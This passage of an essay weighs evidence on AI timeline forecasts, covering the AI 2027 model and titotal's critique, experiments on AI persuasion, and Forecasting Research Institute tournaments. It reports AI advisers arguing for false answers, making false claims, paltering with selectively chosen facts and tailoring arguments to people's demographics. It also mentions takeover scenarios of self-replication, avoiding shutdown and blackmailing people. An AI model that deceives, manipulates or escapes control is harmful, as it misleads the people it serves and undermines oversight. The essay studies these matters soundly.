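A prover who usually lies will therefore do worse on average than an honest one, and the estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. But the extra computing power needed grows quickly with the number of claims per round and the precision required. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the honest prover's guaranteed score is only 1/256, and η must be smaller than that.

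The guarantee for honest provers assumes provability and stability. Provability means the AI can correctly answer every smaller question in its own argument. Stability means that if each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose two thirds of a hundred studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most of them do. Here ρ is 4, so a 2% chance of error in each study makes the conclusion wrong at most 8% of the time. A chain of a hundred necessary steps, each with an independent 2% chance of error, would fail 87% of the time.

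If there is no stable way to break down an argument, the debate rejects it even if it is correct. So the result shows how to avoid being fooled by bad fragile arguments, but not how to recognise good ones.

An earlier version of the paper itself contained a flaw that careful people missed. The way it defined stability caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error. The corrected version, dated July 2026, keeps the main idea but uses a different assumption.

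People who read AI forecasts can do roughly what the estimator does. A reader who can't say which step of the four-step argument is wrong can still put a probability on each step and multiply them to get the chance that all four hold, rather than simply accepting the argument. Since the steps aren't independent, each probability should assume that the earlier steps hold.

### The timeline model behind AI 2027

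*AI 2027* is an unusually good test of how well scrutiny works, because its creators published their code and offered money to people who found errors. In the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, the nonprofit behind the scenario predicted when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods went roughly like this:

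1. Start from the length of task at which AI succeeded 80% of the time, which was about 15 minutes in early 2025.
2. Assume that this length will double, with the first doubling taking about four and a half months.
3. Estimate how long the tasks must be before an AI counts as a superhuman coder. One forecaster's central estimate was a month and a half of human work, and the other's was ten years.
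4. Bring the date forward to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

The forecasters gave 45% weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They gave most of the rest to growth in which every doubling takes the same time, before accounting for AI's help with research.

The other method started from the date AI was predicted to reach the top scores on RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering. It then added time for the gaps between doing well on a benchmark and doing the real job. It also used the time-horizon trend and the same allowance for AI's help, so the two methods didn't support the conclusion independently.

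### What titotal found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this model, after rewriting its rules as equations and going through its roughly 300 lines of code. The authors replied briefly at once and in full that December, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

| titotal's criticism | The authors' reply |
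|---|---|
| The code's estimates of AI's past effect on research make no sense | Conceded: a bug |
| A widely shared graph didn't come from the model | Conceded, though they think it mattered less than titotal does |
| One argument for superexponential growth pointed the other way | Conceded |
| The RE-Bench stage had no purpose | Mostly conceded, and dropped from the next model |
| Superexponential growth had too much weight | Disputed: they would now give it more |
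| The model was too complicated for so little data | Disputed |
| Nobody should base life decisions on such a model | Disputed: the alternative is intuition alone |

The bug was in the fourth step. The model used a multiplier for how much faster AI research goes with AI's help. This was about 1.1 in early 2025, and Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, expected it to reach 8.5 by the time of a superhuman coder. To get the values in between, the code multiplied the whole figure by a constant factor, so halfway to a superhuman coder, research would go at √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1, times its normal speed. Lifland had meant to do this only to the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9.

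titotal noticed that something was wrong by running the model backwards. For 2022 the multiplier came out at about 0.6, as if AI had been slowing researchers down. The written explanation wasn't precise enough to reveal the mistake, so even a very careful reader of the text would have missed it.

The superexponential curve was more controversial. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one takes 10% less time than the last, then infinitely many doublings take:

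4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The starting point doesn't appear in this formula. If we ignore AI's help with research, getting from 15 minutes to a month and a half of work takes about ten doublings, or 29 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds would require another 36 doublings, but would add only about 15 months. titotal thought this showed the curve was a strange choice.

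The authors replied that nobody should change the starting point alone. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much less capable AI should also have a longer first doubling. That seems right, and it answers the nanosecond example, but it doesn't explain why each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. At 5%, the 45 months would become 90, and at 20% they would become 22.5. The original model fixed this figure at 10%, although a later version allowed for uncertainty about it.

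titotal also drew two accelerating curves through METR's eleven data points. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one had gone to infinity and the other had reached tasks of only a few months. The authors agreed with this point and said they liked it. It may be the most serious criticism for a reader, because she could check every step of one curve and find nothing wrong. She would notice the problem only by drawing another curve herself.

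The critic, titotal, was able and motivated but made mistakes too. titotal first said that the write-up had left out an important parameter, then found it in a table and apologised. titotal also spent weeks questioning the authors about a graph but missed another bug in its code, which the authors discovered long after the critique.

### Who had checked it before

The authors had hundreds of people review the text before publication, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. They thank nearly eighty by name, including Karnofsky, Sempere, Mowshowitz and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It seems that a review this large would find almost any flaw.

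But most of the reviewers were checking the scenario. One author later wrote that they had sent the timelines write-up to everyone who got the later drafts, but almost none of them seemed to have looked at it. They also asked a few professional forecasters to review it, mainly to estimate its parameters. Nobody raised the problems titotal found. The author guessed that the timelines model got about 5% as much effort as the scenario.

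A hundred reviewers won't find the bugs in code that none of them opens. If they report no errors, that is good evidence about the parts they read, but someone who hears only that "hundreds of people reviewed it" doesn't know which parts those were.

Finding the flaws didn't require expertise in AI, either. titotal claimed only some familiarity with AI, but had experience with computer models and was willing to spend a lot of spare time on this one. An AI expert who read only the scenario would have been no better placed than a novice to find these flaws.

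This is one case, and it is famous partly because titotal found so many problems. It can't show what share of AI forecasts have serious flaws. But few forecasters publish their code and pay people to find errors in it, so similar mistakes in other forecasts probably go unnoticed for longer.

### What happened to the conclusion

Fixing the bug in the fourth step moved the simpler method's median date for a superhuman coder back by about nine months. The AI Futures Project also calculated the combined effect of every correction and improvement that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had suggested, plus a few of its own. With Lifland's estimates, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

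The AI Futures Project then replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did, largely because AI speeds up research less before that point in the new model.

Mowshowitz agreed with several of the criticisms but thought they changed "only the price", meaning the forecast's numbers, and left the fundamental findings alone. He added that those numbers are what people debate when they debate timelines. The corrections cut the probability for 2027 by almost half but made much less difference to the outlook for the next ten years, since a median of 2029 is still well within that period.

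The authors also say that their views never rested on the model alone. They gave weight to the view of many researchers at AI companies that 2027 was plausible, and Lifland's overall median was later than his models' because he expected factors the models left out to cause delays. Kokotajlo said they first set the story in 2027 because that was his median, based on arguments about training AI agents and a crude early version of the model. Later modelling and other new evidence moved his median to 2028 before publication. He also said they would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible, so the model was as much a check on their views as a source of them.

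This is a fair defence of the conclusion, but it means a reader can learn less from failing to find a flaw in the model. By the averaging argument, if finding a serious flaw would barely lower her credence, failing to find one can barely raise it, unless she expected to find one. Defenders who would call the model inessential if somebody refuted it can't also present it as strong support when nobody has.

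Hidden errors do not always make a forecast too early. The later bug in the graph made it show faster progress in 2025 than the model's typical path, so new AI systems seemed to support the forecast less than they should have. The authors also say that correcting some key estimates in a well-known model by the researcher Tom Davidson would bring its median for transformative AI forward from about 2040 to about 2030. The chance of an undiscovered flaw is therefore a reason to widen the range of likely dates in both directions. There may still be a bias toward early dates, because forecasters who expect transformative AI soon are more likely to look for a bug when their model gives 2060 than when it gives 2027.

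Suppose a reader studied the timelines write-up in April 2025, relied on the model alone, and found nothing wrong. Before checking, she thought there was a 40% chance that the model had flaws as serious as these. She would have put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at 55% if it had no such flaws and 30% if it did, so her credence should have been 45%. If she could catch 30% of such flaws, finding none should have raised it to about 47%. If she could catch 90%, it should have risen to about 53%, but she could not have come close to that rate without opening the code. She would have learned more by asking how many people outside the project had examined the model, since hardly any had at the time.

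## Whether persuasive arguments tend to be true

Most people who read an AI forecast never open its code. They go by whether the argument convinces them, which is evidence for the conclusion only if true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. The **truth advantage** is the extra success that persuaders have when the claim they argue for is true. It translates directly into a likelihood ratio:

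likelihood ratio of being convinced = share convinced when the claim is true / share convinced when it is false

Researchers can measure both shares by choosing questions with known answers and randomly assigning the persuader an answer to defend. Most recent experiments use AI models as persuaders because a model will usually argue for either side on request.

These experiments measure whether people are convinced by an argument, which is not quite the same as whether they can rebut it. Someone who can't answer an argument but still doubts its conclusion would count as unconvinced. The experiments are still the closest measurements anyone has of how well people's reactions to arguments distinguish true conclusions from false ones.

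### Advisers who are right and advisers who are wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that used 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than an Earth shrunk to the same size. Participants got about half of the questions right. They rated their confidence in each answer, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI model that the researchers had told which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

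The table gives the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in that last conversation. "Feedback" means participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, participant unsure | 95% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, participant unsure | 90% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, participant sure and correct | 67% | 21% |
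| Experiment 3: no feedback, participant sure and correct | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people learned to distrust a bad adviser, though 61% of those who were unsure still followed it after watching it fail four times. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. These participants had resisted false claims more than true ones in the earlier conversations, but they didn't conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

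To estimate how much more persuasive advisers are when arguing for the truth, Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record couldn't distort the result. AI advisers persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% of the time when arguing for a falsehood, a likelihood ratio of 1.14. The gap depended on how confident people had been beforehand. For people who had been 50% confident, the predicted rates were 83% and 82%, so being persuaded was almost no evidence that the adviser was right. For people who had been 90% confident, the predicted rates were 77% and 60%, a ratio of 1.28.

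Staying unconvinced was better evidence than being convinced. At 90% confidence, people remained unconvinced by 23% of true claims and 40% of false ones, a ratio of 0.58. Someone who gives a claim a 10% chance should therefore rise to about 12.5% if a long conversation convinces her, and fall to about 6% if it doesn't. This assumes her initial 10% was sensible. In these experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, although the researchers had picked questions people tend to get wrong.

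The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones and gave everyone feedback. The AI was more persuasive overall, but the humans were more clearly persuasive when their claims were true, succeeding with 65% of true claims and 33% of false ones. Much of this difference came from advisers who had to argue against the answer they had given themselves. They succeeded 74% of the time when the answer they argued for was true and 26% when it was false. Advisers who argued for their own answer succeeded 56% and 43% of the time, a gap that could easily be chance. People who write AI forecasts generally believe them, so this second comparison is the relevant one, and in it true claims succeeded only 1.3 times as often as false ones.

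Made-up facts probably account for some of the truth advantage too. AI advisers made false statements in 94% of the conversations where they had to defend a false answer, and participants may have noticed some of these falsehoods. A careful forecaster can be wrong about 2030 without saying anything false about 2026.

### When the right answer pays

The participants in those experiments had no money at stake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders for convincing them. The quiz mixed trivia, illusions and forecasting questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

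| Persuader | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | Likelihood ratio of choosing an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% | 2.4 |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 1.8 |

The last column divides the share of people who chose the persuader's answer when it was right by the share who chose it when it was wrong. With Claude, the ratio is 82.4/44.9, or about 1.8. People who took the quiz alone chose right answers 2.4 times as often as wrong ones, because they already knew something about the questions. A persuader pushed people towards whichever answer it was defending, so their agreement became weaker evidence that the answer was right. The ratio fell further with more skilled persuaders.

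This supports part of the case for holding firm. A reader convinced by a brilliant essay should trust her conclusion less than one she reached by herself from the same facts. But the ratio stayed well above 1, mostly because people brought their own knowledge to the quiz. Someone who knows nothing about AI research has much less knowledge to bring to an essay on timelines.

### Facts, apparent facts and selected facts

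*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found that people respond mostly to the facts in an argument. If they responded only to charm, their reactions would be no guide to whether the argument was true. In two experiments, 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory either discussed it with an AI or read an AI's response to it. In the first experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

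| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| AI's answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI uses no facts or reasoned counterarguments | 3.8 |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly made a difference, although the experiment could have missed differences smaller than six or seven points. In the second experiment, a single message written for the participant had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. Who participants think they are talking to doesn't seem to matter much either. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others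 that they were talking to an expert, and belief fell by about as much in both groups.

All of these conversations argued against dubious beliefs, so they can't show whether people respond to facts or to anything that looks like a fact. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for it or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of these theories false and 2% true. With a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. With the standard version, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The difference in size between the rise and the fall was not statistically significant for either version. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy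 theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them.

Large changes of mind were more common when participants heard arguments for the true side. Arguing against the theory moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while arguing for it moved 7% that far. A large change of mind may therefore be better evidence that an argument is true than a small one, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 in this case.

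The researchers also told the AI to use only accurate claims. Arguing against conspiracy theories then worked about as well as before, but arguing for them raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15% of those conversations the AI failed to make the case, often because listing the facts led it to argue the other way. When it did make the case, the effect was about 64% as large as in the standard version. It did this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which psychologists call paltering.

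Paltering is a serious problem for anyone who tests an argument by checking its claims one at a time. A reader could confirm METR's doubling times, AI companies' spending and every benchmark score in a case for short timelines, and still not know which facts the author left out. The author may not know either, since people who believe something notice the facts that fit it. Checking claims is still worthwhile, because false claims accounted for much of the effect in the original experiment, but it can't replace looking for omitted facts.

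Some things that persuade people have no connection with truth. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate social and political questions with each other or with GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, sex, education and politics, it was more persuasive than human debaters 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without that information it had no clear advantage. Yet details such as a person's age are not evidence about whether, for example, schools should require uniforms. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, early flattery predicted success, and Liu and colleagues found that Claude's edge over human persuaders was associated with its heavier use of words like "completely". Readers can watch for flattery and absolute language, but it is harder for them to notice that an argument suits people like them, especially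 if they heard it from friends who share their outlook.

### One adviser or two

Hearing both sides helps people judge claims accurately, at least on questions with checkable answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, one AI adviser argued for a single answer, which was wrong about half the time. In others, two AI advisers argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the participant could question both. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two advisers and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one.

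Their results also show how much a change of mind was worth as evidence that the first answer had been wrong:

| | Switched when the first answer was wrong | Switched when the first answer was right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser, low initial confidence | 54% | 41% | 1.3 |
| One adviser, moderate confidence | 47% | 36% | 1.3 |
| One adviser, strong confidence | 42% | 27% | 1.6 |
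| Two advisers, low initial confidence | 62% | 12% | 5.2 |
| Two advisers, moderate confidence | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Two advisers, strong confidence | 33% | 13% | 2.5 |

The second adviser helped mainly by stopping people from giving up right answers. People with wrong answers corrected them about as often with one adviser as with two.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after debates between humans and 74% after hearing one human adviser, and dishonest advisers fooled them 40% of the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of sessions with a single adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used questions about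 little-known developments in science and technology. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no real difference.

A reader of AI forecasts should therefore read the best sceptical reply before deciding how much weight to give her failure to find a flaw. But she shouldn't expect a ratio as high as 2.5. When judges got a debate wrong in the 2024 experiments, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, mostly by choosing poor quotations. If one side of the timelines debate has put in much more work, as Sempere suspects about AI risk, a reader who hears both sides may be comparing how well they prepared. There is also some evidence that false positions can have an advantage in groups. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar judges discuss a question, judges in a correct minority gave up their answers more often than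 judges in a mistaken minority did. The pattern reversed in more varied panels, which is a reason to discuss timelines with people who don't all read the same forecasters.

### A talk about extinction at Harvard

Very few experiments have measured how hearing a serious argument about advanced AI changes people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a Harvard event in March 2026. Soares spent about 13 minutes presenting the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. Before and after the event, attendees chose a range for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming that AI companies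 went largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

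This result might mean that the argument works only on people who don't know enough to resist it, but an excellent argument could produce much the same pattern. Someone who has heard an argument many times has already taken it into account and, unlike a newcomer, has no reason to update again. Two of the ten experts account for the group's four-point fall.

The newcomers' reaction is still a little suspicious. They chose to attend a talk based on a book with that title, so they must have expected a case for high risk. By the averaging argument, they should have allowed for that in advance, so a talk of about the expected quality would have left their views roughly unchanged. Perhaps the talk was much better than they expected. Or they may have underestimated how convincing any prepared speaker would be, or felt some pressure to agree because the survey came straight after the talk.

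The survey measured views on AI risk, not timelines, and someone can become more worried about AI without expecting it any sooner. The attendees had also chosen to come, and the speaker was one of the survey's two authors. What matters most for judging the talk is whether it moved the audience towards the right answer, and even a perfect sample could not show that, because nobody knows the right answer.

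### How detail can raise a credence

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because whenever the story with the detail is true, the story without it is true too. People often judge otherwise, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. About 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

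Professional forecasters made the same mistake. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked a second group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a suspension would also happen. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though a suspension could also happen without an invasion. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it seem more likely.

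Imagining or explaining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to picture Jimmy Carter winning and others Gerald Ford, and people tended to give better odds to the man they had pictured. Lee Ross and colleagues had people read a patient's case history and explain why the patient might later have done something, such as run for office. Explaining the event made them think it more likely, even if they had known from the start that it was hypothetical. Steven Sherman and colleagues found that the effect depends on how easily people can picture the outcome. Students who imagined catching a disease with familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, but students who struggled to imagine vague symptoms thought it less likely.

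Plausible stories can mislead experts too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists worked through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might or might not secede. Many raised their probabilities for one outcome after another, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who drew on many different ideas and were usually the better forecasters. Being good at seeing how things might happen seems to make it easy to believe too many scenarios at once.

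Tetlock's results suggest a check for someone who has just read a scenario such as *AI 2027*. She can write an equally detailed story in which transformative AI takes ten to thirty years, and another in which it takes longer or never comes. Suppose the three outcomes feel 50%, 60% and 40% likely. These add up to 150%, so at least one is too high, and shrinking all three in proportion lowers her credence in short timelines to 33%. This method is crude, because one story may have better evidence than the others, but it stops her from giving short timelines extra credence just because somebody wrote that story first.

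Scenarios can provide evidence too. If a reader's credence was low because she couldn't see any way for AI to transform the world so soon, a plausible path removes that reason for doubt. But listing the steps an outcome requires, rather than just picturing it, can also lower a credence. It did for Demski, who asked what would have to happen by when and found little time for it.

Stories also seem to persuade less than facts, at least on some subjects. When the AI in *Just the Facts* had to argue without evidence, it used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, and its effect fell by about two thirds. But those stories were about past events and false beliefs. A detailed forecast combines a story with real measurements, so a reader may mistakenly think the story is as well supported as the measurements.

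### Arguments without an answer key

A timelines argument most resembles the conversations in which participants received no feedback. The reader won't soon learn whether the forecast was right, so she can't easily tell a reliable forecaster from a fluent one. She is also likely to be unsure, and unsure participants were about as easy to persuade of false answers as of true ones. The author is probably sincere, like the human advisers who defended their own answers, and in those conversations the advisers had little or no detectable truth advantage.

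On those figures, being convinced by a one-sided case for imminent transformative AI has a likelihood ratio between 1 and 1.3. A reader who starts at 28% should end up between 28% and 34%. If a case for the opposite conclusion would have convinced her just as much, as Alexander worries is true of him, she should stay at 28%.

The comparison is imperfect in both directions. The persuaders in most of these experiments had to defend an assigned answer, whereas forecasters choose their conclusions after studying the subject. A reader therefore has some reason to trust forecasters before reading their arguments, but that trust rests on their judgement, and she shouldn't count it again when she finds an argument persuasive. On the other hand, mistakes were probably easier to expose in the experiments, even compared with a debate about AI between two excellent advocates. A good explanation can make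 the answer to a physics question obvious, and judges of the COVID-19 claims could weigh citations to published research, but no source contains the date of transformative AI.

A reader can reproduce some of the better conditions by reading capable opponents side by side and looking for facts that each leaves out. Feedback is harder to get, but in the first experiment, four rounds of it taught people more about whom to trust than the conversations did. For AI timelines, the nearest equivalent is a forecaster's record on questions whose answers are now known.

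## What happened when disagreeing forecasters argued at length

Those experiments tested brief encounters, mostly between an amateur and a persuader. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice had well-informed people argue about AI for much longer, once for about four months and once for eight weeks. Neither side persuaded the other of much in either case. Both times the main dispute was about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, but it turned out to depend heavily on timelines.

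### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 forecasters were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, by Williams's count, and about thirty of the experts specialised in AI. Over four stages, participants worked in teams to refine their own forecasts, and each team wrote up its members' main arguments. The organisers rewarded accuracy and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, persuasive reasoning that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

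Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and gave higher scores to those who came closest. The final medians, which Hadshar reports, were still far apart:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
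| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

In both groups, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts were less worried than the rest. Among AI experts, the top fifth gave a median of 0.24% for extinction, but that was only five people, so it is weak evidence that people worry less once they understand the other side. Superforecasters predicted others' forecasts better than experts did only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known.

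Different timelines seem to explain a good part of the disagreement about extinction risk. A survey after the tournament asked participants to suppose that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, which is one way to define transformative AI. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 3%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters', but was now three times as high. The comparison is rough because the survey worded the extinction question slightly differently from the tournament.

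In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues discuss why the groups hadn't converged more. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. One participant said that team discussion had died down as the tournament went on. Another was unprepared to argue with clever people who thought AI was hype, having spent so long on a website where people take AI very seriously that they had mostly forgotten such people existed.

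### Eight weeks on one question

To test these explanations, the institute ran an **adversarial collaboration** in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to find what would settle their dispute. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. All had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The organisers found them with help from Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project, and expected each to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%.

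The sceptics first read a series of essays by Karnofsky arguing that this could be the most important century in history. Participants then debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views and look for questions that might change their minds. Most of the sceptics also attended sessions with outside experts on AI risk. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The institute paid for up to ten hours a week and gave the sceptics extra reading, so the difference in hours doesn't show that they were more open to persuasion.

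The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Probability of catastrophe | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly and their mean fell slightly, so their forecasts as a group hardly changed. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error.

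Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but they didn't generally credit the sceptics. GPT-4 had just come out, and three said they had lowered theirs because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously, or seemed likely to. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing a catastrophe as the project defined it, and the last gave no reason.

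In log odds, the median sceptic moved about 3% of the way towards the concerned group's starting point, and the median concerned participant moved about 5% of the way towards the sceptics'. According to conciliationism, people who regard each other as peers should move much further, so the two groups evidently didn't see each other as peers. The median sceptic's odds of catastrophe rose by a factor of 1.2. If a reader's odds of imminent transformative AI rose by the same factor, a credence of 10% would become about 12%.

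### Agreement about powerful AI, disagreement about what follows

The forecasters also considered "powerful AI", defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Both groups thought it likely by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned.

But the two groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

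The groups also disagreed widely on whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median probability was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and the highest sceptic's probability (11.2%) was below the lowest in the concerned group (15%). This was the project's closest question to one about transformative AI, though 2070 is much more than ten years away.

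In terms of the four-step argument, the sceptics mostly accepted that AI would eventually do nearly all human thinking, but doubted that far stronger systems would soon follow and transform the world. They gave several reasons:

- Some important tasks might still need people even after AI could do 95% of them, as had happened with self-driving cars.
- Power in the physical world requires physical abilities, which would take longer to develop than cognitive ones.
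- AI might run out of useful training data.
- People might choose not to use powerful AI widely, or might find it too expensive.

The median sceptic thought there was about a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 without widely deploying it, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. Concerned participants replied that AI wouldn't need robots, because it could act through computer systems or through people it had bribed or blackmailed. They also expected AI that matched human researchers to speed up AI research.

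When the organisers asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a collapse in human well-being, much of the disagreement turned out to be about timing:

| When AI causes at least one of these disasters | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not within a thousand years | 70% | 60% |

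These are medians for separate questions, so the columns needn't add up to 100%. They suggest that the sceptics weren't simply dismissing the danger. Many of them thought even their own low forecasts of extinction were worryingly high.

People who agree on timelines can also disagree about risk. If the economy grew by 15% in a year, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried about catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their minds. Those eight thought such growth would show that people could control very capable AI. So a sceptic could have come to expect transformative AI much sooner and still lowered their estimate of the risk. The small changes in the risk forecasts are therefore only indirect evidence about how far eight weeks of argument can move someone's timelines.

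### Scoring a crux

A **crux** is a question whose answer would change a disputant's mind on the main issue. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 candidates, nearly all about events before 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 candidates. They spent about an hour on each of four more questions, some of which were fuller versions of questions from the 33.

For each candidate question, the forecasters estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the risk of catastrophe if it was yes. The researchers could then use the averaging argument to work out the risk if the answer was no. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show some dangerous ability by 2030, in which case she would raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't, she must lower her estimate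 to about 15.7%.

To score how informative a crux is for one person, they used a measure that amounts to the expected fall in her uncertainty:

value of information = H(P) − [P(yes) × H(P if yes) + P(no) × H(P if no)]

Here P is her credence in catastrophe and H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when she is certain. Learning whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of H(P). Alice's crux removes only about 2%, but it would still have been among the best questions for the concerned group.

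A second score measured how much a crux would narrow the gap between two people. The best question was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The example in the report uses a sceptic and a concerned participant under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake | Yael |
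|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% |

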